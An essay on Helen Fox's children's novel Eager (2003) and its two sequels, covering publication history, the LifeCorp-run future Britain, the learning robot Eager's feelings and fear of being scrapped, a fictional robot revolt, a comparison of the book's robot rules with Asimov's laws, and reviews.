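# Helen Fox's Eager (2003) and its sequels: a children's robot that learns to feel

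## Helen Fox, the 2003 novel and its future Britain

*Eager* is a children's science fiction novel by the English writer Helen Fox. Hodder Children's Books published it in 2003, and Fox later wrote two sequels. It is set in Britain at the end of the 21st century, where robots do most of the work and a single company, LifeCorp, supplies nearly everything people need. The title character is EGR3, called Eager, an experimental household robot whose inventor built him to learn from experience as a child does. Eager feels wonder, excitement and loss, and he wants to know whether he is alive. Other thinking machines in the novel include a talking house, an ageing robot butler called Grumps and LifeCorp's glamorous new model, the BDC4. The human characters treat some of these machines very differently from others, not always for good reasons.

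Fox, born in 1962, read history and modern languages at Oxford and worked as a primary school teacher, a marketing executive and a tour guide before she turned to writing full time. She also trained and worked as an actress, and rediscovered her love of creating stories during those years, according to the author note on Google Play's *Helen Fox* page. *Eager* was her first novel.

### Editions and sequels

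Biblio's record of *Eager* dates the 298-page British hardback to 18 September 2003, and Bookwire's listing puts the Hodder paperback in August 2004. Kirkus Reviews (2004) gives 8 June 2004 as the release date of the American hardback from Wendy Lamb Books, an imprint of Random House. The American paperback followed on 24 January 2006, according to its publisher, Penguin Random House, and an ebook in December 2008, according to FictionDB. FictionDB lists no translation, but its list covers only American editions. The American editors changed the spelling but kept the British vocabulary. In the opening chapter, which the online shop Desertcart reprints, the cat is "gray" and the baby wears a nappy.

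Catalogues variously date the second book, *Eager's Nephew*, to 2004, 2005 and 2006. The 2005 date belongs to the Hodder paperback, which Awesome Books dates to 14 April 2005 and marks as a new edition. There was also a British hardback, which the Australian bookseller QBD lists without a date, but its ISBN comes directly before the paperback's. The four British editions of the first two books have consecutive ISBNs, hardback then paperback each time, and the first book's hardback came out most of a year before its paperback. A similar gap for the second book would fit the 2004 date on Fantastic Fiction.

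FictionDB's page on *Eager's Nephew* dates the American hardback to September 2004. That must be a mistake, since Kirkus Reviews gives the American release date as 8 August 2006 and FictionDB itself lists the same imprint's library binding under August 2006. Most likely, the book appeared in Britain in hardback in September 2004 and in paperback in April 2005, then in the United States in August 2006. An American paperback came out in December 2007.

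FictionDB lists one edition of the third book, *Eager and the Mermaid*, a March 2007 paperback, and no American version. TheBookSeekers lists the publisher as Hachette Children's Group, to which Hodder belongs.

### LifeCorp's Britain

In a passage quoted by Terri, a Goodreads reviewer, Fox describes LifeCorp as the provider of "transport, food, water, learning centers, factories, houses, and almost everything else". The learning centres have replaced schools. A government still exists, since Terri counts its officials among the few people who can have a BDC4. But according to Bookshare's synopsis of *Eager*, LifeCorp is a global company that makes all the major decisions, and the earth's natural resources are reserved for the technocrats.

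The technocrats are the highest of three classes, and many of them work for LifeCorp. Below them are the professionals, such as the Bell family, who live in the suburbs and have talking houses and robot butlers but cannot afford the newest models. At the bottom are the city dwellers, whose jobs have gone to robots. Amanda Northrup, another Goodreads reader, adds that people live in separate neighbourhoods according to their careers. Nobody starves or is homeless. One of Fox's characters acknowledges this on page 135 before listing what people still have to fight for: the freedom to say what they want, to travel and live where they want, to choose their own jobs and to build their own things. LifeCorp's Britain meets its people's needs but decides where they go, much as its people do with their robots.

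The class system is plainest in who gets to travel. The technocrat Morris family are rich enough to take holidays, as the reviewer in Books for Keeps notes, but Mr Bell is not. In the first chapter, he tells his children that he is going to build a factory for LifeCorp and admits he is somewhat disappointed that the site is on the edge of the city. He had hoped for Italy or Tanzania, "so I'd be allowed to travel". He says this lightly, and neither child finds it odd.

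On pages 66 and 67 an adult explains to Fleur, the Bells' teenage daughter, how the country came to this. When the speaker was Fleur's age, food no longer nourished people, traffic had seized up, the rivers and seas were polluted, trees were dying, and floods, droughts and hurricanes kept coming. The poor were getting poorer while others went on buying things they did not need. The speaker's parents responded by living more simply. The speaker's generation thought this was not enough, and thousands of young people demanded healthy food, clean air and, above all, a fairer system. The real changes came later, when petrol started to run short.

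In this account, the protests come first, but things change only when the fuel fails. The young people got the clean air they wanted, but the fairer system is harder to find, because the country keeps its resources for the technocrats. The cleanliness also depends on sending waste into outer space, well beyond the earth's orbit. This comes up on pages 194 and 195, when the characters discuss the plastic bags, toys and toothpaste tubes of the twentieth century, which people now dig up and turn back into oil.

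### The house that says it is not a machine

The novel opens with EGR3 standing in a small dark room, watching the sea. Chapter 1 then moves to the suburbs at dawn, where the Bells are asleep.

The Bells live in a glass and steel house that Mr Bell designed. Their neighbours, who also live in glass houses, have put up tall hedges, but the Bells have only a low brick wall because they believe a beautiful house is for other people to enjoy too. The house stays awake all night, checking the garden for intruders, measuring the barometric pressure and then looking in on each sleeper. Fleur is so far under her duvet that the house has to zoom in on her middle to make sure she is breathing. It barely glances at her younger brother, Gavin, who is sprawled across his bed. Mr Bell is muttering, so the house considers whether he has a fever, finds no other symptoms and decides that he is coming to the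 end of a dream. The family doesn't find any of this sinister. Later in the novel, in a passage Terri quotes, Mr Bell tells one of his children that he and their mother agreed when they built the house that it would be dreadful to spy on their own children. Although the house can see everything, the parents have chosen not to ask it what the children are doing.

Gavin comes down first, in a bad mood. He is sure he told the house to wake him with his favourite music, but a voice screeched "Wakey! Wakey!" in his ear. When he asks where everyone is, the house starts to tell him in a soothing feminine voice, and he snaps that he did not expect an answer. Besides, the house is not supposed to be on in the dining room, because his mother dislikes having machines there.

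"I am not a machine," the house replies. Gavin says that of course it is, it just has no body, and orders it to turn itself off. After a long pause, the green light by the door starts to flicker, and after a longer one it goes out.

Gavin frowns at this, because he has learnt that a machine should have no personality except one its owners may choose for it, as a setting like the wake-up music. The house's behaviour does not feel like a setting to him, and if asked, he would call the house stubborn and sulky. He could be wrong, since a faulty alarm and a slow switch would produce the same morning. But Fox has already encouraged the reader to see a personality in the house by describing the night from its side for a page or more, with the house considering, deciding and reassuring itself. By the time Gavin tells the house that it is only a machine, the reader has spent longer with it than with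 him.

### How people keep robots in their place

On page 13, a robot explains that its ancestors assembled cars and television sets in the twentieth century and could not think, which implies that the present generation can. A society that fills its kitchens and nurseries with thinking servants needs ways to keep them harmless, and the chosen personality is the mildest method in the novel.

The firmest is a set of built-in rules, which Terri quotes from page 96. A robot must never harm a human being or allow anyone else to do so. It must never do anything that might endanger a human being, which is much stricter because it also rules out taking risks with people. It must not damage itself or another robot, except one that is putting a person in danger.

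The rules as Terri gives them don't mention obedience. Ordinary robots obey because people design them that way. The Kirkus reviewer contrasts Eager, whose maker programmed him to think, with robots that follow orders, and Ashley Fitzpatrick, writing on Goodreads, says the older models do what people tell them and aren't allowed to learn. A robot that cannot learn will not pick up bad habits or get better at its job, and its owners replace it when it wears out.

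### Soup for breakfast

The Bells' butler, Grumps, has reached that point, and nobody can repair him. One Goodreads reader puts his age at fifteen, and Terri attributes his trouble to a failing timer, which leaves him unsure what time of day it is.

Mr Bell comes in carrying the baby, Charlotte, and he and Gavin check the table for clues to what breakfast will be. Mr Bell thinks the side plates do not look "too ominous". Mrs Bell and Fleur arrive and look too, and Fleur concludes that it will be cereal and toast. Then Grumps rolls in, squeaking and whirring, and wishes them good evening. He fetches a large tureen from the food lift and announces soup.

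"Soup!" says Fleur. "For breakf--?"

Her mother shushes her, saying, "You'll hurt his feelings," and thanks Grumps. He lifts the lid on a tureen of tomato soup and stands holding it while the family stare. Mrs Bell suggests perhaps they might have a ladle, and some cereal and a yogurt for Charlotte. Grumps says he forgot and is most sorry, and squeaks away down the hall.

Mrs Bell will not have machines in the dining room, so she evidently does not count Grumps as one, or at least not as the kind she bans. Yet the chapter suggests she has this the wrong way round, because it gives more evidence of a mind in the house than in Grumps. Fox describes the house's thoughts at length, but Gavin tells it to switch itself off. She describes Grumps almost wholly from outside, by his noises and his gravelly voice, and the family sit in front of a tureen of soup at breakfast rather than upset him. They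 are polite to him because he has a body, a name and years of service, and because he apologises, which the house does not. Those things show very little about whether he has feelings to hurt.

The family are polite to Grumps, but they are also thinking of replacing him. On pages 17 and 18 somebody remarks that humans do not last for ever "and neither do machines". One of the children objects to a comparison with animals, telling Mrs Bell that animals are alive, while robots are just machines running on an energy supply. The child is told that animals need an energy supply too, and get it from food. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that needing an energy supply does not distinguish a robot from a dog. There may still be some other difference. Mrs Bell had hushed her daughter over a bowl of soup, but Grumps hears the worse news of the family's plans from the house, which her son had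 told to be quiet. Grumps describes this in a scene that the reviewer for the website Kidsreads, whose review a reader copied on to Goodreads, calls poignant.

### The BDC4 and the professor

The obvious replacement would be a BDC4, LifeCorp's new robot, if the Bells could afford one. It is tall and eerily human, and LifeCorp sells it under the slogan "Robot by name, friend by nature". The Morrises buy one for their daughter Marcia, Fleur's best friend. Its name, Boadicea, fits the letters BDC much as "Eager" fits EGR, and was also the name of the queen who led a British revolt against Rome. The robot replaces Fleur as Marcia's best friend.

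Mr Bell is an architect, and LifeCorp is his new client. Several summaries, including the Kidsreads review, call him a LifeCorp employee, which would put the household closer to the technocrats than it is. In the first chapter, he and his colleagues have won a competition, held the previous summer, to design LifeCorp's new factory. The entrants had to keep it secret, and he looks guilty when Gavin asks why he never mentioned it. He has put on a smart jacket to meet the company's top people.

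He goes elsewhere for a robot, to his friend Professor Ogden, a scientist, and takes Gavin with him. Ogden has a prototype that he wants to place with a family, because he cannot teach it everything about life in a computer simulation. The loan gives the Bells a robot they could not otherwise have had, and they can keep Grumps, because the new robot, EGR3, is to be his assistant.

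## How Eager learns and comes to feel

Before EGR3 reaches the Bells, he sees the sea, or something that looks like it. In the opening lines, which a Goodreads reader copied out, waves tumble and roar below the small dark room where he stands. He is presumably inside one of the computer simulations that Professor Ogden uses to train him, since a room like that would not usually have a sea beneath it.

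On pages 56 and 57 of the American edition, Ogden explains that this is not enough, because simulations can teach the robot about the physical world but not about love, loyalty, kindness, joy, compassion, courage, fear, envy, anger or loss. Envy is a feeling, courage is closer to a habit, and loss is something that happens to a person, but perhaps they all depend on something mattering to someone first. A robot could learn how waves move by watching a virtual sea, but it is harder to see how it could learn loss from a program that Ogden can always restart. His case is weaker for fear, since a good enough simulation would frighten anyone who took it for real. Surprisingly, he also wants the robot to know about envy and anger, which a company selling butlers would leave out.

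Alan Turing made a similar proposal in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which was to build a machine like a child's mind and then educate it as one would a child. Fox may or may not have known of it. Turing wanted a machine that could think, whereas Ogden also wants his to learn about love and loss.

Ogden lends the Bells a robot, Eager, whose program lets him "question, reason, and exercise free will" as well as obey, according to the description on LibraryThing, a website where readers catalogue their books. Janice, a reader on Goodreads, writes that he lacks the built-in "prime directive" to serve humans and do no harm. If she is right, Ogden is relying on the Bells, who have a baby, to teach Eager not to hurt anyone.

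### Charlotte and the clothes washer

Eager tries to clean the baby, Charlotte, in the clothes washer. Amanda Northrup mentions this on Goodreads, alongside Grumps's breakfast soup, as an example of the novel's humour. Eager presumably reasons that the washer cleans dirty things and Charlotte is dirty. A rule against endangering people would not have stopped him, because to apply it he would have needed to know that a washer is dangerous for a baby.

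Grumps makes his mistake with the soup because his timer is failing, so he may well bring in another tureen tomorrow. Eager, by contrast, works properly but lacks a fact, and once somebody has told him, he need not make the same mistake again.

On page 182 a robot, most likely Eager himself, defends this way of learning. Nobody can program robots to know everything, he says, so they have to learn, "and learning involves mistakes". He believes the same is true of humans. He is right about programming, since no programmer could list in advance every household object that should be kept out of each machine. But "we robots" is too broad, because most of the robots in the novel do not learn at all. And even if a learner is bound to make mistakes, the Bells still have to decide which ones they can accept. Eager has a butler's duties but only as much experience as a toddler. Parents keep a toddler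 away from the washing machine until the child knows better, and they don't put the child in charge of the baby.

Charlotte is learning too, but too slowly for Eager, and the reviewer in Books for Keeps picks out his impatience with her as one of the book's comic touches. Unlike an older brother who has forgotten how long he took to learn to talk, Eager never went through that stage. He came to the house with a grounding in the physical world, while Charlotte, still in a high chair, is starting from nothing. So the publisher's description of him as learning "as a child would" is only partly true. Like Charlotte, he learns from what happens to him, but he knew more at the start and learns faster.

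His impatience is also a first hint of feeling. It is no use to a robot in a nursery, and Ogden probably didn't build it in. More likely, it comes from expecting something of Charlotte and not getting it.

### Awe, and then fear

According to the synopsis on the website of the bookseller Blackwell's, Eager feels wonder, excitement and confusion, and is in awe of the glamorous BDC4s. One Goodreads reader notes that he is not as sleek as they are. His awe proves mistaken, given what the BDC4s go on to do, but it is an easy mistake for a newcomer, and rich families like the Morrises have made it too. He has to correct his feelings through experience, just as he does his ideas about laundry.

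His fear is better founded. According to another Goodreads reader, Eager notices that people throw away and deprogram robots that do not work to their liking, and he begins to worry about death and how to prepare for it. The Kidsreads reviewer calls him obsessed with death, and puts "kill" in quotation marks when describing what people do to robots they no longer need.

Before what he sees can make him afraid, Eager has to recognise that the discarded robots are the same kind of thing as he is, that the people who discard them are the same kind of people as his own family, and that he could therefore be discarded too. He has an example at home, since he is there to help Grumps, a butler whom the family have talked of replacing. As a prototype on loan, Eager has even less claim on the Bells than Grumps has.

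A Goodreads reader recalls that later in the story Eager starts to feel that the family are using him. The Bells tell him they are not, and he stays. This feeling is more complicated than fear of the scrapheap, because the same chores would insult him only if he thought the Bells didn't care about him.

### Socrates on the gobetween

Eager and Gavin discuss death, among other subjects, with Socrates. The gobetween can simulate almost any surroundings, and according to Blackwell's, people can use the "gobey", evidently its nickname, to call up Socrates and other philosophers. Terri, whose Goodreads review is the source for most of what follows, calls him Sophocles, who was a playwright, but Kirkus Reviews, Books for Keeps and Blackwell's all call him Socrates.

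Terri copies out the lines without naming the speakers, but they sound like Socrates. On page 88 somebody asks how we can know about death before we die, and then "how can you have a good death without a good life?" On the next page somebody defends asking such things, because without questions, how will we ever know? The real Socrates argued similarly at his trial. In the *Apology*, Plato's version of the speech, he tells the jury that to fear death is to think you know something you do not, since nobody knows whether death is bad. Fox's questions also lead Eager away from what he cannot find out and towards how he lives, which he can do something about.

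In a conversation about mistakes on page 99, a character asks, "You were ignorant of the facts and now you know better?" and calls this a step towards the good life. By this view, Eager's own mistakes, such as trying to launder a baby, are part of becoming good, so long as he learns from them.

All this is better comfort for Gavin than for Eager, though. Gavin will die one day whatever his family think of him, but what Eager fears is up to other people. Living well does little to protect him from it, as Grumps's case shows.

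It is also odd that Eager learns any of this from Socrates, since Ogden lent Eager to the Bells because simulations could not teach him about life. Ogden may still have been right, because Socrates mostly asks questions, and Eager needs a life outside the gobetween to answer them. Eager lives among people who throw robots away, which is how he learns that it happens, and Socrates helps him think about it afterwards.

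### The loss of Grumps

According to Janice on Goodreads, Grumps is destroyed, rather than scrapped, when someone or something tries to get hold of Eager. Eager thus loses the robot he came to assist.

Charlotte Neal, another Goodreads reader, describes Eager and the reader working out together what it means to feel grief "for something that wasn't ever really alive". She assumes that Grumps was not alive, but the novel leaves this less certain, since he describes hearing of the family's plans. Eager's grief can be real either way, just as people really grieve for houses and ships, which feel nothing. His sorrow is therefore evidence of his own feelings, but not much evidence of whether Grumps had any.

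On page 207 one of the humans is embarrassed by a similar feeling. "We humans are a stupid lot," this person says, for making a fuss about a machine (which may well be Grumps), and wonders whether it has to do with the way humans are made. Human nature might explain the fuss, but Eager is not human, so his grief needs another explanation. Perhaps Ogden, who made him, made him able to miss someone, or perhaps he learned to by watching the Bells.

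### Evidence for Eager's feelings

One Goodreads reader says Eager learns emotions by watching others. A sceptic in the novel could argue that a robot that learns this way might pick up the signs of grief without the grief, much as a small child at a funeral looks solemn because everyone else does. Eager's behaviour alone would not show whether he feels anything, since the BDC4s also behave in a very human way because they have memories from dead people.

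Eager's fear of death is the best evidence against the sceptic's view that he is only imitating the Bells, because it is hard to see whom he could have copied it from. The Bells are not afraid that somebody will deprogram them. Eager reached that fear by reasoning about his own position, which no one else in the family but Grumps shares. This does not prove that he feels anything when he thinks about death, since a robot could work out that it was in danger and take precautions calmly.

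What other people think of Eager is weaker evidence, because the people in the novel take to robots easily and can be wrong about them. Gavin and Eager become close, "like best friends" in one Goodreads reader's words, but Marcia Morris's best friend is also a robot, a BDC4.

The reader is much better placed, because Fox tells the story partly from inside Eager's mind. She writes in the third person and moves between characters' points of view, sometimes mid-chapter and without warning, which Charlotte Neal found hard to follow. When a narrator of this kind says that a character is frightened, he is frightened. The pronouns also suggest that Eager has feelings. The narrator calls EGR3 "him" in the second sentence of the book, while Ogden still calls his own invention "it" some fifty pages later.

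In the first chapter, as Desertcart reprints it, Fox's narrator says the house is "satisfied" that Fleur is breathing. That may be only a manner of speaking, since people say much the same of thermostats without meaning it. But Eager's wonder, his fear and his wish to know whether he is alive make up a large part of the story, which would make little sense if he had none of them. So the reader knows that Eager has feelings, while the characters still have to argue about it. Gavin can judge only by what Eager does and says, as anyone outside a novel would have to.

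### "Alive like the trees"

When the characters discuss whether robots are alive, they try out several tests, and none of them works for long.

The Bells' early talk about animals and robots brings up the need for an energy supply, but that test is far too broad. According to Blackwell's, the kettle in this future asks how many cups of tea people want, and it needs energy too. A better test would consider what the energy is for. Charlotte's yogurt helps her grow, whereas a robot's battery only keeps it running. Eager would fail this test, but none of the Bells takes the idea that far.

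On page 201 somebody gives a robot, evidently Eager, a more careful answer. He is "sort of alive" because he can see, think, talk and move. But he is not alive in the way trees are, because "we're organisms and we can reproduce ourselves", and he is a machine.

Reproduction is a familiar test of whether something is alive, but mules are obviously alive and usually sterile. Charlotte can't reproduce yet either. We could apply the test to a species, or to the dividing cells inside a mule, but then it would no longer be about the individual who asked. Robots might one day pass some version of it by building other robots, and one of them already talks of having ancestors.

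The ability to see, think, talk and move is a worse test for life, but it is closer to what Eager wants to know. The Bells' house can see, think and talk, and it lacks only a body, as Gavin pointed out to it. The virtual Socrates can discuss the good life better than most people can. The lime tree in the Bells' front garden is a living organism but can do none of these things. The speaker on page 201 contrasts trees with Eager, who can do all of them but is not an organism.

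Ten pages later the conversation turns to self-awareness. Somebody mentions the idea that animals are not aware that they exist, or at least "cannot reflect on their actions". Eager does reflect on his actions, and he could hardly fear his own death without some idea of himself. But if being alive meant being self-aware, a dog might not be alive, and a baby of Charlotte's age would be a doubtful case. Feeling doesn't seem to require self-awareness either, since a dog need not reflect on its existence to feel pain when someone treads on its paw.

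On page 212 the subject is whether people have free will or something greater controls what they do. For Eager, that something would be Ogden, a man he has met, who wrote his program, including the part that lets him choose. One could argue that choices produced by a program are not Eager's own, but Gavin did not choose his temperament or his parents either, and nobody in the family concludes that he never decides anything. Much of what Eager decides also depends on his experiences since leaving the laboratory, which Ogden did not program.

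Each test goes wrong because the question of what it means to be alive combines whether something can feel with whether it is an organism, which takes in food, grows and reproduces. People and dogs are organisms that can feel, so we seldom need to separate the two questions in ordinary life. We do need to separate them for Eager. He is not an organism, as the person on page 201 correctly told him, but Fox's narration makes plain that he can feel. His fear of death is part of that ability to feel. If the Bells scrapped him, they would put an end to somebody who had dreaded it, whereas cutting down the lime tree would kill an organism that had never minded anything.

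## The robot revolt, the ban and what robots are owed

LifeCorp's BDC4 robots have only recently gone on sale, in a few large cities, when Eager comes to live with the Bells. They can hold a conversation, remember things and show emotion, according to a LibraryThing reviewer, and Marcia Morris soon prefers hers, Boadicea, to Fleur. The line "My best friend prefers her robot to me", quoted from the novel on LibraryThing, is almost certainly Fleur's. She insists that she is cross, not unhappy, but admits that she misses Marcia, even though Marcia was spoilt and selfish half the time. Fleur put up with these faults because she liked Marcia, whereas the Morrises suppose that Boadicea does so because LifeCorp built it to.

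Then the BDC4s start going missing for long stretches. Gavin and Eager notice them holding secret meetings, and Fleur joins the investigation. On Goodreads, Terri describes a scene in a hotel room with a Sea Captain Bradoc "an the other BDC4s". Her wording implies that Bradoc is a BDC4 too, and his name, like Boadicea's, contains the letters B, D and C in that order. Gavin has meanwhile learnt of an underground movement against LifeCorp, so the company has human enemies as well, but the kidnappers turn out to be robots.

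Readers differ on how many people the BDC4s capture. Janice mentions one human, while a December 2015 reviewer mentions hostages. Another LibraryThing reviewer says that Eager saves the head of LifeCorp, who may be the captive Janice means. If so, the robots chose their victim with some care, since a BDC4 that only wanted to hurt a human could more easily have attacked someone at home.

Eager defeats the BDC4s by radio. LibraryThing's first reviewer explains that simple robots in the novel run on batteries and advanced ones on radio waves, and Terri lists telepathy and radio transmitters among the book's inventions, so the BDC4s may get both their power and their messages by radio. According to the December 2015 reader, Eager works out how to pick up their signals and draws them to the edge of a cliff, where they all fall to their deaths. Charlotte Neal had to reread what she calls "Eager's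 cliff dive", so he may have led them over by jumping himself. He survives and appears in two more books.

Afterwards Fleur and Marcia make up, and Professor Ogden takes charge of LifeCorp. Mr Bell wonders about making all robots like Eager from now on. On page 254 somebody calls the events "a sorry tale of ambition and hubris", which Terri takes as a comment on the power of large corporations. Ten pages earlier the characters discuss Icarus, and one of them says that being human partly means reaching for things beyond us: "The secret is to know when to stop." LifeCorp didn't know, but it isn't obvious that Ogden did either. He gave a robot free will and sent it to a house with a baby in it. This turned out well, but according to Bookshare's synopsis, the characters have questions for him as well as for LifeCorp.

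The synopsis ends with the question of whether Eager is alive. Somebody has told him that he is not alive in the way trees are, and the novel's last sentence, according to LibraryThing, is "Unseen by them, a blossom fell."

### Other people's memories

Janice says the BDC4s differ from ordinary robots because LifeCorp loaded them with the personalities of dead people and left out the "prime directive", which she says Eager also lacks. Rebecca, another Goodreads reader, says the BDC4s seem human because of their transplanted memories, though she doubts that memories would work that way.

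Someone in the novel says on page 258, about twenty pages from the end of the American edition, that "Memories shape who we are" and that most adults yearn for at least part of their "lost world". The line comes late enough that it may belong to the explanation of the revolt, and it suggests a motive. People who died in the later 21st century could have remembered petrol, foreign travel and a time before LifeCorp made all the major decisions. A robot with such memories would remember choosing a job and going home from it, and could object to waiting on Marcia Morris without being faulty. The readers don't state this motive, but it would explain why the BDC4s went after the head of LifeCorp.

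LifeCorp probably used dead people's memories to save time. Ogden places Eager with a family and waits for him to learn, which is a slow way to produce one robot, and LifeCorp had a whole model to sell. A dead person's memories supply a lifetime of love and loss at once. But that love is for people the robot will never meet, and not for Marcia, whereas Eager is attached to the people he lives with.

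Gavin thinks machines should have only the personalities that people choose for them, as the BDC4s do. No reader says whether the dead agreed to have their personalities used this way.

All this makes the fall from the cliff less comfortable than a villain's end usually is in a children's book. If the BDC4s had emotions, Eager killed several feeling beings who each remembered being a person. He had good reason, because a human life was at stake. But the readers who describe the fall don't mention anyone mourning Boadicea as Eager mourned Grumps, though Marcia had called the robot her best friend.

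### Fox's rules and Asimov's

The rules on page 96 can be compared with the best-known robot laws in fiction, which the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced in his 1942 story "Runaround". Under these laws, as given on a University of Michigan page, a robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they would break that first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other duties.

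Fox's first rule is much the same as Asimov's. But in place of Asimov's duty to obey, the rules that Terri quotes have the ban on endangering people. She marks cuts in her other quotations with dots but uses none here, so she probably left nothing out of the middle. A rule about orders could still come just before or after the lines she copied. Janice's "prime directive" includes serving humans, which suggests that the novel has something like it.

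Fox's rules forbid a robot to harm itself but don't require it to protect itself from others. The lines Terri quotes make no exception for orders, whereas Asimov puts obedience above self-protection, so an owner could order a robot into a furnace and it would have to go. But Asimov's robot must protect itself when nobody has ordered otherwise. Fox's rules would allow a worn-out robot butler to stand still while somebody took it apart.

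Fox also forbids robots to harm one another, a rule that is not among Asimov's laws. It protects a robot from other robots but not from its owner, who is much more likely to scrap it. The rule could exist to protect property rather than out of concern for robots, since they are expensive and a household with two would not want one to damage the other.

The rules make an exception for harming a robot that is endangering a human, so they would have let Eager destroy the BDC4s while they held a hostage. It is less clear that they would have let him jump, because the exception doesn't cover harm to oneself. Read strictly, it would allow a robot to push the BDC4s over the cliff but not to lead them over. Asimov's rules would have allowed the jump, because they put a robot's own survival last. If Eager dived deliberately to lead the BDC4s over, as it seems, the rescue may have needed a robot that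 could break Fox's rules.

Eager probably learns not to hurt people. Only Janice says that the rules are not built in, but the other evidence mostly fits. Eager is living with the Bells by page 96, and the conversation about ignorance and mistakes comes three pages later, so somebody may be teaching him the rules at that point, though he could also be reciting rules he already has. The LibraryThing reviewer who describes the rescue credits the family with teaching him the value of life.

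In that case the missing directive cannot be the whole cause of the revolt, because Eager lacks it too and does not rebel. The novel compares a robot that grew up in a family to robots sold with somebody else's past, and the first turns out better. The comparison is not quite fair, because Eager had the Bells and an inventor who took an interest in him, while Boadicea had Marcia. Nobody finds out what a BDC4 would have been like after a few months with the Bells.

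### Nobody asks Eager

According to Terri, free will, the right to be free and the right to be happy come up on page 21, but she does not say whose rights they are. The family have not met Eager yet, so they can't be discussing his rights. They were talking about replacing Grumps three pages earlier, so they may still be discussing him, but they may equally be discussing the children. When Mr Bell tells one of the children on page 37, "You've a right to privacy like anyone else", he seems to mean any other person.

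According to the Books for Keeps reviewer, Eager and Gavin later discuss rights and freedom, among other topics, with Socrates. By then Eager has some experience of lacking both. A Goodreads reader writing in October 2018 says that Gavin and his father "are asked to be a family" for the robot, but no reader mentions anyone asking the robot. In Ogden's defence, Eager had never met a family and could not have known what he was agreeing to. Parents don't ask babies whether they want to join the household either, but Eager, unlike a baby, is lent out as a butler's assistant and has to work from the start.

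Later, when he feels used and the Bells reassure him, he stays with what another reader calls "the first family he ever had". This is a better sort of consent, because he now knows what life with them is like. It is still not quite free, because as a prototype he would have nowhere to go except back to Ogden, and he has seen what people do with robots they don't want.

The Bells treat their own robots well. They keep Grumps when he can no longer tell breakfast from supper, and they listen to Eager's complaint. But this treatment depends on the Bells' kindness and on Ogden lending them a second robot for free. A robot with a less patient owner could not appeal to any of the rules on page 96.

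### The ban in *Eager's Nephew*

The second book opens twenty years later. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, the law now forbids scientists to build robots that think for themselves and feel emotion, and Eager and others like him have spent years in hiding. A summary on LibraryThing says the ban has been in place for ten years, so it would have begun about a decade after the revolt. People either never carried out Mr Bell's idea of making every robot like Eager, or used the years before the ban to try it and then gave it up.

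Natalie, a Goodreads reader who had not finished the book, says people do not allow robots like Eager because they can do damage, "as shown in Eager". So the revolt seems to be the reason for the ban, even if the law came some time later.

Ogden, who took over LifeCorp, helps Eager hide. His newest invention is Jonquil. The British publisher's description on Goodreads calls Jonquil "a tinselly structure" that can change shape without limit, and Conan Tigard notes that he can also split into parts. He is Eager's "nephew", presumably because they have the same maker.

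Eager visits the Bells for one week a year, and this time Jonquil stows away. Eager makes him hide from the family to protect them, according to Kirkus Reviews (2006), so the ban evidently puts people at risk as well as robots. Fleur is grown up and has a daughter, Ju, and Marcia has a son, Finbar. Fleur's husband works on a space station, and he does not seem himself when he calls home on the gobetween. The family are caught up in identity theft, international intrigue and disturbing virtual realities. The robots and children investigate with the help of a robot actress who speaks only Elizabethan English, and Eager eventually has to pose as an alien to save Ju's father from an organisation called the ISA.

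Jonquil is new to the human world and, like Eager, needs some time among people. He cannot always tell fact from fiction, though the humans are not much better at it. Laurence, another reader, reports that Jonquil causes havoc at first but ends up saving lives.

### For and against the ban

The revolt in the books is the main argument for a ban. Marcia's experience would make that argument stronger, though no reader reports the novels using it this way. She lived with Boadicea, called it her best friend and apparently suspected nothing. If an owner cannot tell a loyal robot from one that is planning a kidnapping, an inspector visiting for an afternoon is unlikely to manage it. Good character does not make a robot safe either, since Eager meant no harm when he tried to put Charlotte in the clothes washer.

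The first novel hints at the reply to the ban, years before the ban itself. On page 253, just after the revolt, somebody remarks that a robot turning against its creator is "the old story" and that "We love to scare ourselves". The speaker seems to think that people enjoy the fear and may overdo it, though Terri takes the remark as a warning about technology. However, anyone who wanted to protect LifeCorp would also say this.

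The plot of the second book is an argument against the ban, because the illegal robots help the Bells out of dangers that the law does nothing about. Their help shows that Eager and Jonquil are good, which the reader already knew, but not that the next self-aware robot would be.

A better objection, though again not one that readers attribute to a character, is that the ban doesn't address the cause of the revolt. The BDC4s rebelled after LifeCorp gave them dead people's memories and left out the usual safeguards. A law could forbid both practices, but the ban covers every robot that thinks and feels, including the one that stopped the revolt. It also drives the work into secrecy, so Ogden can build a shape-changing robot without anyone checking it.

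The publisher describes a ban on building self-aware robots, while Kirkus Reviews says that the robots themselves are outlawed. Eager's years in hiding suggest that Kirkus is right in practice. The difference matters because a ban on building robots wrongs none of them, since the robots it prevents never exist. It might even be kind not to make more robots that can dread being disposed of, given how owners in the first novel treat theirs. The revolt is a fair reason to stop production, at least until somebody understands what went wrong, but it does not justify making Eager hide, since he already exists and has done nothing that the law was meant to prevent.

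### The round-up in *Eager and the Mermaid*

By the third book the authorities have lifted the ban and Eager can live in the open, but then they start rounding up self-aware robots. According to the publisher's synopsis, which Blackwell's and the children's book site Toppsta carry, a growing technological crisis threatens humans and robots, and humans lack the expertise to solve it. The synopsis gives no reason for lifting the ban. If the authorities already knew they needed the robots, lifting it would have helped bring them out of hiding.

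For years the law treated Eager's mind as a danger, but now the state wants to use it. The authorities would not need to round up robots bound by Asimov's laws, because those robots would obey an order. Eager can refuse, so the authorities hold him captive. They could have asked for his help instead, since he helped humans in both of the earlier books and this crisis affects him too.

The round-up seems harder to justify than conscripting people in an emergency, when there may be no time to wait for volunteers. A human conscript is usually a citizen of the country that calls him up and can expect to go home afterwards. Eager was an outlaw until recently, and the government has already changed its mind about him twice, so it could do so again.

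Captivity does bring Eager robot friends, which the synopsis describes as his greatest dream. One of them is Dulcie, a mermaid who is half dolphin and half animat, or artificial animal. She is apparently both organism and machine, so the answer Eager once got about the trees would not apply to her. The synopsis leaves open whether these new friends are all they appear to be. Eager has reason to take that question seriously because he was once in awe of the BDC4s.

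If the friends are genuine, Eager may be happier in captivity than he was in hiding, and the authorities could cite this as proof that they treat him well. But the first novel mentions a right to be free as well as a right to be happy, and Eager could have made friends with Dulcie without anyone locking them up.

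## Reviews, readers and critics since 2003

Professional reviewers generally liked Eager and his talks with Socrates. They disagreed about the adventure and the human characters.

A reviewer in Books for Keeps, a British magazine about children's books, called Eager "a most engaging character" and thought Fox had worked death, rights and freedom into the story with a light touch. The reviewer found the characterisation "a little thin" but the story original and well paced.

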